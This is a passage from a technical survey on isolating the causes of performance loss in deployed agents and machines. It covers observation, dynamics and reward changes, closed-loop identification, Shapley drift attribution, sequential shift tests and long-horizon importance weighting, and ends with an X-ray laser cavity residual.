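| Dynamics offset of 0.1 begins | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Sensor drifts by 0.01 a step for 100 steps | 0.010 | 0.011 | Climbs to 0.109, then stays at 0.100 |
| Dynamics offset grows by 0.001 a step for 100 steps | 0.001 | 0.002 | Climbs to 0.100 and stays there |

The two slow faults never differ by more than 0.009, so the engineer could tell them apart only by already knowing, to within 0.009, how a worn actuator's offset develops.

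Frisk and Krysander (2015), in *Structural methods for analysis and design of large-scale diagnosis systems*, find a similar pair of faults in an electric motor. Sensors measure its current, speed and net torque, and the supply voltage is known. A change in the motor's resistance is a dynamics change, and an error in the current sensor is an observation change. Either fault makes the measurements violate the equation that relates voltage, current and speed. The current also determines the torque the motor generates, but this relation can't be used as a check because the load is unknown. A second current sensor would separate the two faults, as would a sensor for the generated torque or the load.

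Frisk and Krysander's method uses only which variables appear in which equations, so it scales to models too large to analyse by hand. One truck engine model has 532 equations in 528 unknowns, which leaves only four equations as checks for seven possible faults in sensors and actuators. Frisk and Krysander warn that the method gives best-case results. Faults it finds separable may still be hard to separate in practice, as with the F-16 sensor and actuator faults that push the residuals in almost the same direction.

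### Relabelling the world

The sensor bias is one case of a more general ambiguity. Suppose an agent previously observed the state s directly but now observes o = h(s), where h is an invertible map. The map might add a constant, convert metres to feet, mirror an image or swap two input channels. The dynamics P, the reward R and the distribution of starting states μ do not change.

Now imagine another world in which the sensors still work and everything else has changed to match:

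- Starting states: μ̃(z) = μ(h⁻¹(z))
- Dynamics: P̃(z′ | z, a) = P(h⁻¹(z′) | h⁻¹(z), a)
- Reward: R̃(z, a) = R(h⁻¹(z), a)

The new dynamics map z back to an old state with h⁻¹, take one step under the old dynamics P, and map the result forward again with h. This gives h∘P∘h⁻¹, and the new reward is R∘h⁻¹.

To prove that the two worlds produce the same data, take any record o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁, and so on. In the world with altered sensors, only one sequence of states could have produced these observations, namely h⁻¹(o₀), h⁻¹(o₁), and so on. The probability of the record is therefore

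μ(h⁻¹(o₀)) · π(a₀ | o₀) · P(h⁻¹(o₁) | h⁻¹(o₀), a₀) · π(a₁ | o₁) · …

In the relabelled world, the observations are the states, so the probability is

μ̃(o₀) · π(a₀ | o₀) · P̃(o₁ | o₀, a₀) · π(a₁ | o₁) · …

By the definitions above, each factor in one line equals the factor below it. The rewards also agree, because R(h⁻¹(o), a) = R̃(o, a) at every step. So every possible record, with or without rewards, has the same probability in both worlds. (For continuous states, the densities need an extra factor for how much h stretches space, but the argument is the same.) The proof holds for any policy π, so no choice of actions can distinguish the two worlds.

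With h(x) = x + 1, the relabelled dynamics of the example plant are z′ = 0.9(z − 1) + u + 1 = 0.9z + u + 0.1, which has the same dynamics offset of 0.1 as before. The push of 1.0 at the start moves the state from x to h(x).

Research on how models learn hidden states includes several forms of this result. *Rethinking State Disentanglement in Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that when the observation function is invertible, the underlying decision process is equivalent in value to one that uses observations as states. *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (2024) proves that, for a class of models with smooth observation functions, two models produce the same data exactly when a smooth, invertible map turns one into the other.

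The ambiguity also appears in experiments. In *AdaRL*, Huang, Feng and colleagues (2021) classify the changes in their test games by whether they affect observation, dynamics or reward. In the video game Pong, they count new colours, image sizes and noise levels as observation changes, but count rotating the image as a change in "state dynamics". Either label fits the rotated images, because a turned camera and a turned playing field look the same on the screen.

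### Hidden states make it worse

In the relabelling proof, someone who knew that the sensors were healthy could conclude that the world had changed. But when sensors reveal only part of the state, a change in the dynamics can be undetectable. *Toward Learning POMDPs Beyond Full-Rank Actions and State Observability* (Shaw, Manderson and colleagues, 2026) describes two worlds with the same observation function but different dynamics that an agent cannot tell apart by any sequence of actions.

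Each world has three positions in a row, and the observations reveal at most whether the agent is at the left end. One action, "float", moves the agent at random. In the first world, floating takes the agent from the left end to the middle, or from the middle to the left end, with probability 0.5 each. In the second, these probabilities are about 0.526 and 0.475. The chance of going from the left end to the middle and straight back is 0.25 in both. The remaining probabilities are also adjusted so that every longer sequence of observations is equally likely in both worlds.

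*From Likelihood Convergence to Parameter Convergence in POMDPs* (2026) shows that, for a similar pair of models, any estimation method has the same distribution of results under both, because every dataset is equally likely under both. Even infinitely many runs would not distinguish the models. A different signal could distinguish such models. In the original version of Shaw and colleagues' task, for example, the agent earns a reward in the middle position. If a log included that reward, the middle and right-hand positions would no longer look alike, and their method could recover the dynamics.

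### What breaks the tie

A second sensor makes the causes distinguishable if h affects only one of the two sensors. In the example plant, the second sensor raises the rank to 2, which is why the five-residual table could separate sensor faults from dynamics faults. But if both readings pass through the same faulty software, h alters both and the causes are again indistinguishable.

Knowing what cannot change also helps. If a software fault scrambles the pixels of a camera image, objects in the relabelled world would have to jump between distant points, which physics rules out. Relations that hold by definition, which Chow prefers, are useful here too. If the readings violate the one between velocity and acceleration, a sensor must be wrong. If a robot always starts at its charging dock and suddenly reports a starting position one metre away, either its position sensor is wrong or somebody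 has moved the dock.

Data from varied environments can narrow the possibilities for h. *Meta-iLaD* (2026) proves that, with enough variation and some further conditions, a learner can recover the hidden state except for the order of its components and an invertible transformation of each one. This rules out maps that mix components, but not a constant bias or a wrong scale in a single component, which are among the most common sensor faults.

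When none of this is available, researchers often assume that few things change at once. *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis* (2022) states this as the hypothesis that a shift in the data comes from changes in only some of the mechanisms that generate it. Its method scores each candidate explanation by how many mechanisms must have changed. If an independent instrument measures the reward, this favours the biased sensor, which requires a change only in O, over the relabelled world, which requires changes in both P and R. Without a logged reward, each explanation requires one change, so counting does not distinguish them.

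*Phenomenological Causality* (2022) gives a reason to trust the count. In its example, a child places a ball on a track and a light barrier further along takes a measurement. Replacing the child changes one mechanism, and so does moving the light barrier. Making both changes together look like a single change of another kind would take contrived tuning. The relabelled world likewise needs a dynamics change and a reward change that match exactly, which seems very unlikely to happen by accident.

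### When counting changes misleads

However, the dynamics and the reward can also change together because one person changed both for the same purpose. Suppose the owner of the example plant decides that x should be 1 instead of 0, and installs a constant feed that adds 0.1 at every step. That size is a natural choice because it holds the plant at the new target without any help from the agent (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 = 1). The log now follows y′ = 0.9y + u + 0.1, with a reward of −(y − 1)² − 0.1u². Once the feed is running, these are the same equations that a sensor bias of 1.0 would produce. Counting changes would therefore lead us to blame the sensor, even though it is healthy.

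A repair based on the wrong diagnosis may even appear to work. If the engineer subtracts 1 from each sensor reading before it reaches the policy, the agent will steer the plant to x = 1, as the owner wants. The two worlds are equivalent for control, so any repair made between the sensor and the policy works equally well in both. But replacing the sensor would not help, and applying the same correction to an alarm that uses the reading would make the alarm go off one unit too late. The ambiguity therefore matters to a technician who has to decide which part to replace, but not to an agent that only needs to recover its score.

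Counting can also go wrong when one hidden change looks like several. For example, an overheating control cabinet may cause the sensor to drift and the motor to weaken. *Identifying Structural Biases from Causal Mechanism Shifts* (2026) distinguishes intrinsic shifts, which happen in a variable's own mechanism, from shifts that appear in the data because of hidden causes. It assumes that intrinsic shifts are independent and that each occurs in fewer than half of all comparisons between settings. Under these assumptions, variables that repeatedly seem to shift together probably share a hidden cause. Detecting this requires records from many settings, but someone diagnosing a single deployed agent often has only records from before and after the change.

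Huang and colleagues also assume few changes. They prove that a learner can identify which parts of the state are subject to change and whether the reward function changes, but only for agents that observe the state directly. Such agents have no separate observation function, so the theorem doesn't cover whether a learner can tell a change in observation from a change in dynamics.

### A reward computed from the faulty sensor

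An independent reward signal can replace the second sensor. With one sensor, two of the five earlier residuals remain, the prediction error r₂ and the reward check r₄, and together they give each cause its own signature. In many systems, though, a program computes the reward from the same reading that the policy receives, and the reward check then no longer responds to a biased sensor:

| Residual | Sensor | Dynamics | Reward function |
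|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Reward check, independent reward | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Reward check, reward computed from the sensor | 0 | 0 | 1 |

When the reward is computed from the observation, a change in the sensor and a change in the dynamics have the same signature. Assuming that few things changed doesn't distinguish them, because the logged reward is still the same function of the observation. The data therefore also fit a relabelled world in which only the dynamics changed.

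Two faults that produce the same log can have very different effects on the true reward. Let the policy be u = −0.82y, which is close to the best possible for this plant and reward. Either a sensor bias of 1.0 or a dynamics offset of 0.1 leads to a steady reading of 0.11, a command of −0.09 and a logged reward of −0.013 per step, so the agent appears to perform almost perfectly in both cases. The log is accurate under the dynamics offset, but under the sensor bias the true state is −0.89 and the true reward is −0.80, about sixty times worse.

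### A frozen policy and an unlogged reward

A reward change is either the easiest or the hardest of the three causes to isolate, depending on what the engineers log. As the formula for a run showed, R does not affect the observations and actions of a frozen policy that does not take the reward as an input. Any record of them is therefore equally probable whether the reward changed or nothing changed. The ratio of these two probabilities, which statisticians use to compare hypotheses, is exactly 1 however long the record is, so the data give no evidence for either hypothesis over the other.

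If an independent instrument logs the reward, a change in the reward is easy to isolate by the same argument, because it affects only the reward check. A fault in that instrument can produce the same result, but a fault in the sensor or the dynamics cannot. The change is detectable only if the agent visits states where the old and new rewards differ.

An agent that keeps learning, or that reads recent rewards as part of its input, will eventually act differently after the reward changes. Its actions are then some evidence of the change, even if nobody kept the rewards. But a change in the agent can alter its actions in the same way. Inferring the reward from behaviour is also difficult in principle. *Structural Estimation of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2020), which tries to recover a decision process from an agent's observed choices, proves that the data cannot completely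 determine the process's components in general. Asking the owner whether the goal has changed is much simpler.

### Fitting a model while the policy is running

The arguments so far require the engineer to know the healthy plant's equations. For a trained agent, the engineer usually has to fit a model to recorded data, often from the agent's own operation. Because the policy responds to the readings, an error in a reading affects the next command. The commands are therefore correlated with the noise, which is a problem because many standard methods rely on the two being uncorrelated.

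A simplified example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a command u raises the measured quantity by exactly u, and a slowly wandering sensor error v adds to the reading, so that y = u + v. The policy commands u = w − Ky, where w is variation from outside, such as a changing target. Let W and V be the variances of w and v. Ignoring delays, an engineer who estimates the actuator's effect by fitting a straight line to y against u gets

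(W − KV) / (W + K²V)

when the correct answer is always 1:

| Situation | W | V | K | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 9 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Sensor error has twice the variance | 9 | 2 | 1 | 0.64 |
| New policy reacts half as strongly | 9 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.92 |
| No outside variation | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1.00 |

The sensor has become less accurate, but an engineer who compares 0.80 with 0.64 would conclude that the actuator has lost a fifth of its strength. A software update makes the same actuator look stronger. Feedback can therefore make an observation change or an agent-side change look like a change in the dynamics, in addition to adding a constant error to the model.

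In the last row, the fitted line describes the policy instead of the plant. Without outside variation, u = −Ky, which rearranges to y = −u/K. Goodwin, Aguero and colleagues (2008) describe this happening on a real plant. Engineers fitted models to records with little outside variation and large disturbances, and controllers designed from these models performed very poorly. Goodwin and colleagues warn that under such conditions the method has a strong chance of estimating the negative inverse of the controller.

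Diagnosis needs outside variation even when the sensors are perfect. If the example plant always runs under u = −0.82y, the readings follow y(t+1) = 0.08y(t). The true model, 0.9y + u, fits these readings perfectly, but so does 0.49y + 0.5u, which describes a plant with an actuator at half strength. Enqvist, in *Modeling and Learning for Dynamical Systems*, lists this lack of information as a separate difficulty from the correlation with noise.

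Several remedies exist. Ljung and Forssell (1999), in *An alternative motivation for the indirect approach to closed-loop identification*, trace the bias to the correlation between input and noise, and show how to avoid it by choosing a suitable model of the noise. Enqvist gives a formula for the squared bias at each frequency:

|B|² = (λ₀/Φᵤ) · (Φᵤᵉ/Φᵤ) · |H₀ − H|²

Here λ₀ is the variance of the random noise source, Φᵤ is the power of the commands, and Φᵤᵉ is the part of that power due to noise fed back through the policy. H₀ describes how the noise actually behaves over time, and H is the engineer's model of it. The bias disappears if H is correct, and it is small if the commands are strong or come mostly from outside the feedback loop.

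This direct approach seems the most suitable for trained agents, because it requires no knowledge of the controller and works however complicated the controller is. The indirect approach first models the whole loop and then uses the known controller to work out the plant. Engineers have an exact copy of a frozen policy, but the usual formulas assume that the controller is linear, and neural networks generally are not. *Closed-loop identification revisited* (1999), which brings the common methods into one framework, also generally deals with linear feedback that does not change over time.

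The choice of method matters for fault isolation too. Naderi and Khorasani estimate the healthy system with correlation analysis, which Enqvist lists among the methods that give biased estimates under feedback. Their approach also requires data from the healthy system with sufficiently varied inputs, which a log of an agent's routine operation may not provide.

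## Statistics: dividing a loss of performance among shifts in the data

A residual shows that an equation no longer holds, but not how much that failure reduces performance. In a system that has run for years, an engineer may find several things wrong at once and want to know which matters most. Statisticians start from the loss of performance and use data from before and after the drop to divide it among the parts of the data distribution that changed. They developed this approach, called drift attribution, for predictive models and business figures, so it has to be adapted somewhat for agents.

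### Swapping one mechanism at a time

The basic method comes from Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues (2021), in *Why did the distribution change?* They start from a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. The variables with arrows into x are its parents. Given the graph, the joint distribution of all variables splits into one factor for each variable:

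P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) · … · P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

Each factor is a causal mechanism, the rule by which a variable depends on its direct causes. The earlier formula for the probability of an agent's run is a product of such factors. Splitting the distribution this way is useful because one mechanism can change while the others stay the same, as when someone replaces a thermometer.

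To measure how much a changed mechanism matters, one can replace that factor in the old distribution with its new version and recompute the average of the quantity of interest. Replacing the remaining factors in turn gives a series of steps that add up to the whole change. The size of each step depends on which factors are already new, so changing the order changes how much is attributed to each factor.

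Budhathoki and colleagues solve this with the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a fair way to divide a joint payoff among the players of a game. It averages each factor's step over all possible orders. Let v(S) be the change when only the mechanisms in the set S are new. With n mechanisms, the share of mechanism d is

φ(d) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {d}) − v(S) ]

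where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain d, and |S| is the number of mechanisms in S. The shares add up to the total change, and a mechanism whose replacement never makes a difference gets zero. Shares can also be negative, since some changes improve matters.

*Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) applies the same idea to a model's performance, with v(S) as the change in the model's average loss. A small shift in the data may severely degrade a particular model's performance even if a much larger one has no effect on it.

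### Three causes and one loss

Suppose an agent's average return has fallen by 65 points after its observations (O), the dynamics (P) and the reward function (R) all changed. An engineer with a good simulator can install any combination of old and new versions and measure the fall:

| What is new | O | P | R | O and P | O and R | P and R | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in return | 10 | 30 | 5 | 60 | 15 | 35 | 65 |

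There are six orders in which to replace the three, but only two different results:

| Order | Step for O | Step for P | Step for R |
|---|---|---|---|
| O before P (three orders) | 10 | 50 | 5 |
| P before O (three orders) | 30 | 30 | 5 |
| Average (Shapley share) | 20 | 40 | 5 |

The reward change lowers performance by 5 points whatever else has changed. The other two changes interact, lowering it by 10 and 30 points on their own but by 60 together, perhaps because a robot can cope with a slippery floor only while it knows exactly where it is. The Shapley value assigns half of the extra 20 points to each. This split is a convention, unlike the seven falls in the first table, which are facts about the system. No measurement could show that it is right and a split of 5 and 15 is wrong, because the extra loss occurs only when both changes are present.

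The shares are also a poor guide to the benefit of a repair. Repairing only the sensor would reduce the fall from 65 to 35, a gain of 30, although the sensor's share is 20. Repairing only the dynamics would gain 50, although their share is 40. An engineer who has all seven numbers should therefore use them directly instead of the shares.

A linear example that Zhang and colleagues solve exactly shows that the convention can attribute a large share of a loss to a shift that would have been harmless on its own. Suppose a model predicts that y equals x, which was correct on average when it was trained. The mean of x then moves from 0 to 2, with its variance staying at 1, and the true slope rises from 1 to 2. The new inputs alone would not increase the squared error, the new slope alone would increase it by 1, and both together increase it by 5. Zhang and colleagues' formulas attribute 2 of that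 increase, or 40%, to the covariate shift and 3 to the concept shift. This division is defensible, since the error would have risen by only 1 without the covariate shift, but someone who sees only the shares could easily misread them.

Zhou, Janzing and colleagues (2026), two of whom also worked on the 2021 method, object to the averaging in *A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution*. In their main example, a product's price affects how many units a shop sells, and the two together determine revenue. They argue that the Shapley value then averages over "impossible orders", so they always replace the price first. In their simulations, both methods came close to the truth when only the price changed, but the fixed order came closer when both changed. That advantage is partly built in, because they defined the true contributions by the same causal order. An agent has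 no such order, because its reading affects its action, which affects the next state, which affects the next reading. O therefore comes both before and after P.

### Estimating the swaps from data

Engineers can rarely install one new mechanism in an otherwise old system, so they have to estimate the result. Zhang and colleagues do this by reweighting the old records. Each record's weight is its probability under the mixed distribution divided by its probability under the old one, so records typical of the new mechanism count for more. They estimate these ratios with classifiers trained to tell old records from new ones. If there are equally many records from each period, an input with estimated odds of 3 to 1 of being new gets a weight of 3. For a mechanism with parents, the weight is the odds of being new given the variable and its parents, divided by the odds given the parents alone.

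The method assumes that the graph is known and all its variables are recorded, that the shift consists of independent changes to individual mechanisms, and that whatever occurs in the new data was also possible in the old. Zhang and colleagues show why the graph matters with two systems in which the same model's error rises by the same amount. In one, x causes y, and the whole loss should be attributed to a shift in the distribution of x. In the other, y causes x, and the whole loss should be attributed to a shift in the distribution of y. Someone who knew only the size of the loss couldn't tell which variable was responsible.

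*Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution* (Quintas-Martinez, Bahadori and colleagues, 2024) relaxes these requirements somewhat. Its method combines the weights with a regression model, which is fitted to the old data to predict the outcome from the inputs, and averages the model's predictions over the new inputs. For each mechanism, the estimate is still correct in large samples if either the weights or the regression is wrong, but not both. The method also needs only an ordering in which causes come before effects, not the complete graph. The old and new data must still overlap, and no unrecorded variable that differs between the periods can affect both the inputs and the outcome.

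Budhathoki and colleagues tested this method in simulations where the correct answer was known and the target was a sum of its causes. With 500 records and a linear model, which suited these data, the errors in all the shares added up to 0.29 on average, for shifts of between 1 and 5. A more flexible model that did not assume a linear relationship did worse.

Zhang and colleagues tested a model that predicts deaths in intensive care, trained on data from hospitals in the American Midwest and applied to hospitals in the South. They removed some older patients from the training data to create a known shift. With only 250 records from the South, the method assigned 29.5% of the rise in prediction error to age. Adding older patients to the training data then reduced the performance drop by 36.6%. This confirms that age mattered, but not that 29.5% was the right share, because the other differences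 between the regions were unknown.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Later work has extended the method to richer data, with less certain results. Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts*, studied models that outline multiple sclerosis lesions in brain scans. Their data cover 53 patients, four imaging centres and seven annotators. A different scanner is an observation change, and a different annotator resembles a reward change, because it alters what counts as a correct answer. These are the drops in the overlap between the model's outline and the annotator's that they attributed to each:

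| What they deliberately changed | Attributed to the scanner | Attributed to the annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator | 1.6% ± 7.1% | 7.4% ± 8.9% |
| Imaging centre | 6.5% ± 9.1% | 2.6% ± 5.8% |

On average, the method attributed most of the performance loss to the correct shift, which is encouraging for such high-dimensional data. But the spread of each attribution is larger than its average, so an individual diagnosis could easily be wrong. The method also attributed some of the loss to the part of the data that was not supposed to change. Gordaliza and colleagues suggest that annotators may have labelled different kinds of cases, but estimation error is another possibility. They have not yet tested the method on synthetic data with a known answer.

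Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, use yes-or-no tests instead of dividing the loss into shares. These tests need less data and no detailed causal graph. They first check whether covariate shift or concept shift has badly affected any sizeable subgroup, and then look for the variables that could explain it. In simulations with a shift confined to a small subgroup, the tests detected concept shifts in 56% of trials and covariate shifts in 94%, compared with 26% and 46% for the best competing tests.

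Attribution can also be useful before anyone knows the correct answers. In *ShapShift*, Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues (2026) explain a change in a model's average prediction by changes in the sizes of subgroups, such as the proportion of loan applicants who are employed and have low incomes. They take the subgroups from a decision tree and report whatever remains as "unexplained". For a breast cancer model made of 100 trees, the unexplained part ranged from 0.4% to 31.2% depending on which tree they used, and they keep the best one. Applied to the actions of a frozen policy, the method could help explain why a vehicle now brakes more often. It would not show whether the extra braking is a mistake, and a small unexplained part does not prove that the chosen subgroups are the cause.

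Zhou and colleagues found that the 2021 method became unreliable with about 30 observations, even with the correct graph, and failed with the wrong graph. Drawing the graph is easier for agents, because the loop of observation, action and next state already provides most of it. For larger software systems, *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (2025) describes maps of the whole system that can serve as the graph.

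### Two running tests and their alarm pattern

These methods compare two complete batches of data. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) instead monitors a model case by case and uses two tests to separate covariate shift from concept shift.

Both tests work by betting. Each new case gets a score for how unusual it is, and the program ranks this score among those of earlier cases. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely. The program starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets that the ranks will not be evenly spread. Without a change, no betting strategy makes a profit on average, and the chance that the money ever grows c-fold is at most 1/c. If the alarm is set to go off at 100 units, the chance of ever getting a false alarm is therefore at most 1%, however long the monitoring lasts.

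The first test scores only the inputs, by their distance from the nearest earlier input, so it responds to covariate shift. The second scores the model's prediction errors. Once the first test signals a shift, the second begins to reweight the old cases so that they resemble the new inputs. If the new errors are in line with the reweighted old ones, the shift is mild and the second test stays quiet. Together, the tests form a small signature table:

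| Test | Mild covariate shift | Extreme covariate shift | Concept shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Errors, after reweighting | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The columns all differ, but the table is not strongly isolating, because an extreme covariate shift that the input test misses gives (0,1), the signature of concept shift. A concept shift that comes with a mild covariate shift gives (1,1), the signature of an extreme covariate shift. This second confusion seems likely for agents, because an agent whose world has changed usually ends up in different states as well.

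Prinster and colleagues evaluated the tests on tables of medical spending, bicycle hire and superconductor measurements, and on images that they corrupted artificially. After a harmless shift in the medical data, ordinary betting tests raised an alarm but the reweighted test did not. With brightened images, it stayed quiet at low and medium corruption and raised an alarm when the corruption was severe. For concept shifts, these were the average delays over 200 runs, in number of cases:

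| Data | Reweighted betting test | Tracking the error rate directly |
|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 |
| Bicycle hire | 190 | 603 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 |

The advantage mostly disappeared under a weaker guarantee, which limits only how often false alarms occur on average. The delays were 102 versus 111 cases, 156 versus 154, and 143 versus 193. The ordinary betting test was also about as fast as the reweighted one, so the weights mainly prevent unnecessary alarms.

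The evidence for the diagnosis itself is weaker. On the medical data, the two tests followed the expected pattern for all three kinds of shift, but the curves are averages over 200 runs and do not show how often a single run would give the right diagnosis.

An input test can also respond to harmless changes. *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (Majumdar, 2025) applied one to camera images from a simulated robot. The test's value rose steeply as soon as the table changed colour slightly, even though an ordinary trained policy copes well with such small differences.

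Another obstacle to using these tests on agents is a condition that Prinster and colleagues added to their main theorem to correct an error in the original version. Each new case may depend on which cases came before, but not on their order. Their covariate-shift test meets this condition because it assumes independent cases. An agent's consecutive steps violate it because the next state depends on the latest state in particular. Using one summary per episode would avoid the problem if the episodes are independent, but a delay of 116 cases would then mean 116 episodes. Prinster and colleagues leave agents to future work.

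### What counts as covariate shift for an agent

In the heated room, taking the thermometer reading as the input and the score as the outcome grouped the four causes into two unhelpful pairs. A better choice is to take the observation and action together as the input, and the next observation and reward as the outcome. The probability of one logged step then has four factors:

d(o) · π(a | o) · p(o′ | o, a) · p(r | o, a)

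Here d(o) is how often the agent sees each observation. A dynamics change is a concept shift in the next observation, and a reward change is a concept shift in the reward. A change in the states the agent visits or in its policy is a covariate shift.

An observation change can cause all of these shifts at once. The sensor bias in the earlier example plant changes the equations that the readings and an independently measured reward follow, so both the next observation and the reward show concept shift. It also moves the reading at which the policy settles, which is covariate shift. With a frozen policy and an independent reward, the full table is:

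| What shifted | Observation change | Dynamics change | Reward change | New policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observations and actions | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Next observation, given both | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward, given both | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Budhathoki and colleagues' test for changed mechanisms could fill in the last two rows. It labels each record with its period and checks whether the outcome still depends on that label once the parents are known. If a program computes the reward from the faulty reading, the first column loses its last 1 and becomes identical to the second, which is the same ambiguity that the residuals could not resolve.

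Singh and colleagues found a real case in which an observation change caused both covariate and concept shift. A model that predicts hospital readmissions lost 6.1% of its accuracy when they moved it to a second hospital. Their tests flagged the same variable, the number of emergency visits, for both shifts. The two hospitals' data had been extracted differently, and after they corrected this, the covariate shift no longer caused a significant loss in any subgroup. They suggest that when a variable is flagged for both shifts, its definition may have changed. That rule is sensible for patient records, but for an agent, a dynamics change also causes both shifts, so the reward is needed to distinguish it from an observation change.

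Hidden state can also make a change in how often states occur look like a change in the dynamics. Suppose a delivery robot has no sensor for the weight of its load, and customers start ordering heavier goods. The same command at the same position now moves the robot less far, so the log shows a concept shift in the next observation. But the dynamics have not changed, and the robot is only heavily loaded more often. Quintas-Martinez and colleagues have to rule out unrecorded variables like this load.

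An engineer therefore also cannot reproduce the three-cause example from a log alone. The log contains the four factors above, which do not include O. Swapping the old sensor for the new one requires the true state, which the agent never receives.

### Why long episodes defeat the weights

Even when the agent observes the full state, a swap is hard to estimate over long episodes. Reweighting old episodes to imitate new dynamics requires one ratio per step, P_new(s′ | s, a) / P_old(s′ | s, a), and an episode's weight is the product of its ratios. The average weight is always 1, but estimation is difficult when the weights are very unequal. The second moment, which is the average of the squared weight, measures this inequality.

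If each step's weight has a second moment of 1.05 and the steps are independent, the weight of a 200-step episode has a second moment of 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000. With Gaussian noise in the dynamics, a second moment of 1.05 per step means that the next state has shifted by only about a fifth of the noise's standard deviation. Even this small shift lets a handful of episodes dominate the estimate. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026), which deals with the same problem in training language models, measures this effect by the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², where w are the weights. This is roughly the number of episodes divided by the second moment, so 100,000 recorded episodes would have an effective sample size of about six.

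Reinforcement learning researchers call this the curse of horizon. They usually encounter it when estimating how a different policy would have performed, where the weights are ratios of action probabilities but multiply in the same way. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives an example in which the variance of the weights is 2.8 for 4 steps, 256 for 16 steps and 5.8 billion for 64 steps. The variance estimated from 100,000 simulated episodes was lower for 64 steps than for 32, because episodes with very large weights are too rare to appear in the sample. An engineer who checks the weights may therefore see nothing wrong. In *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes* (2026), the values often became too large for the computer to represent.

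The variance of the weighted estimate can grow exponentially even when the data are plentiful and varied. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) describes an easy task where this happens although a random policy collects enough information to evaluate any other policy. Estimated ratios, like weights from classifiers, can also introduce bias. *Demystifying the Paradox of Importance Sampling with an Estimated History-Dependent Behavior Policy* (2025) reports that the bound on the bias from estimated ratios also grows exponentially with the number of steps.

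One remedy is to weight each step by how often its state and action occur, instead of multiplying ratios along the episode. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) uses such weights to evaluate policies, but they also become imprecise if the old data rarely cover the states that matter. To swap in only the new dynamics, for example, the engineer would need to know how often each state occurs under the new dynamics with the old policy and reward. If anything else changed too, neither log contains these frequencies. The obvious way to estimate them is to fit a model of the dynamics and run it forward, and an engineer with such a model can also compute residuals.

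Short windows also help. Over 10 steps, the second moment in the example is only 1.6. But a window of 10 steps misses any loss that takes longer to appear, such as the loss when a battery runs flat an hour after the motor began to draw too much current.

### Violated relations and shares of the loss

Residuals and drift attribution answer different questions and need different information:

| | Residuals | Drift attribution |
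|---|---|---|
| Result | The relation that no longer holds | Each mechanism's share of the lost performance |
| Requires | A model of the healthy system | A causal graph, and data from both periods |
| Fault that does not affect performance | Can raise an alarm | Gets a share of zero |
| Two interacting faults | Their effects can cancel or mask each other | Divides the extra loss by convention |

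Residuals seem more useful for maintenance, since they can reveal a worn part before performance drops. Attribution is better suited to deciding which of several known changes deserves attention, and it can use records of a system even if nobody has written equations for it. Only experiments that run both methods on the same faults can show which is more accurate in practice.

Noise also affects reweighting and residuals in opposite ways. Suppose the example plant rests at x = 2 and the coefficient in its dynamics falls from 0.9 to 0.8, which shifts the next state by 0.2. The second moment of one step's weight is 2.7 if random disturbances to the state have a standard deviation of 0.2, and 55 if the standard deviation is 0.1. With no disturbances, the new dynamics produce transitions that never occurred in the old data, so reweighting is impossible. This last case is the easiest for a residual,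 because any nonzero value proves that something has changed.

Both approaches can mislead when two faults compensate for each other. Suppose the thermometer in the heated room reads 2 °C too high and the heater delivers only 90% of the commanded power. The room settles at 18 °C, but the thermometer shows 20 °C and the policy commands 2,000 watts, just as in the healthy room, so the residual is zero. The score falls from 10 to 8, and either fault alone would also reduce it to 8. The Shapley value assigns one lost point to each fault, but repairing only one of them would not improve the score.

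## Tests on industrial machines, with written equations and with learned models

The small plants used as examples so far had exact equations and faults of known size. Working machines have neither, so engineers must test whether fault signatures are still recognisable when signals are coarse, measurements are missing and models are slightly wrong. Most of the tests described here used simulated machines, because real faults are rare and expensive to cause on purpose. The tests on the European X-ray Free Electron Laser in Germany are an exception, because its operators have recordings of real faults.

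### Accelerator cavities

The laser accelerates electrons in several hundred superconducting cavities. Ten times a second, a radio wave fills each cavity for about 1.8 milliseconds. Occasionally part of a cavity's wall stops superconducting (a quench), and the field collapses. The existing detector measures how quickly the field decays at the end of each pulse and switches off the radio power if this measurement differs too much from its running average. Eichler, Branlard and Timm (2022), in *Anomaly Detection at the European XFEL using a Parity Space based Method*, examined 34 of these shutdowns from 15 weeks in 2020 and found that only 18 were real quenches.

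Their alternative is a parity equation. The field in a cavity has two components, p and q, and without an electron beam it follows

dp/dt = −ωp − δq + 2ωf,  dq/dt = δp − ωq + 2ωg

Here f and g are the components of the incoming wave, and ω describes how quickly the cavity loses energy. The detuning δ is the gap between the wave's frequency and the cavity's own resonance. Nobody can measure δ directly, but each equation can be solved for it, and in a healthy cavity the two answers agree. Their difference is the residual. Multiplied by pq to avoid dividing by small numbers, it becomes

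r = 2ω(pf + qg) − ω(p² + q²) − (p·dp/dt + q·dq/dt)

This amounts to an energy balance, which is the energy supplied minus both the energy lost and the growth in stored energy. Detuning only rotates the field between p and q, so it cancels out. This is useful because sudden detuning was one cause of false alarms.

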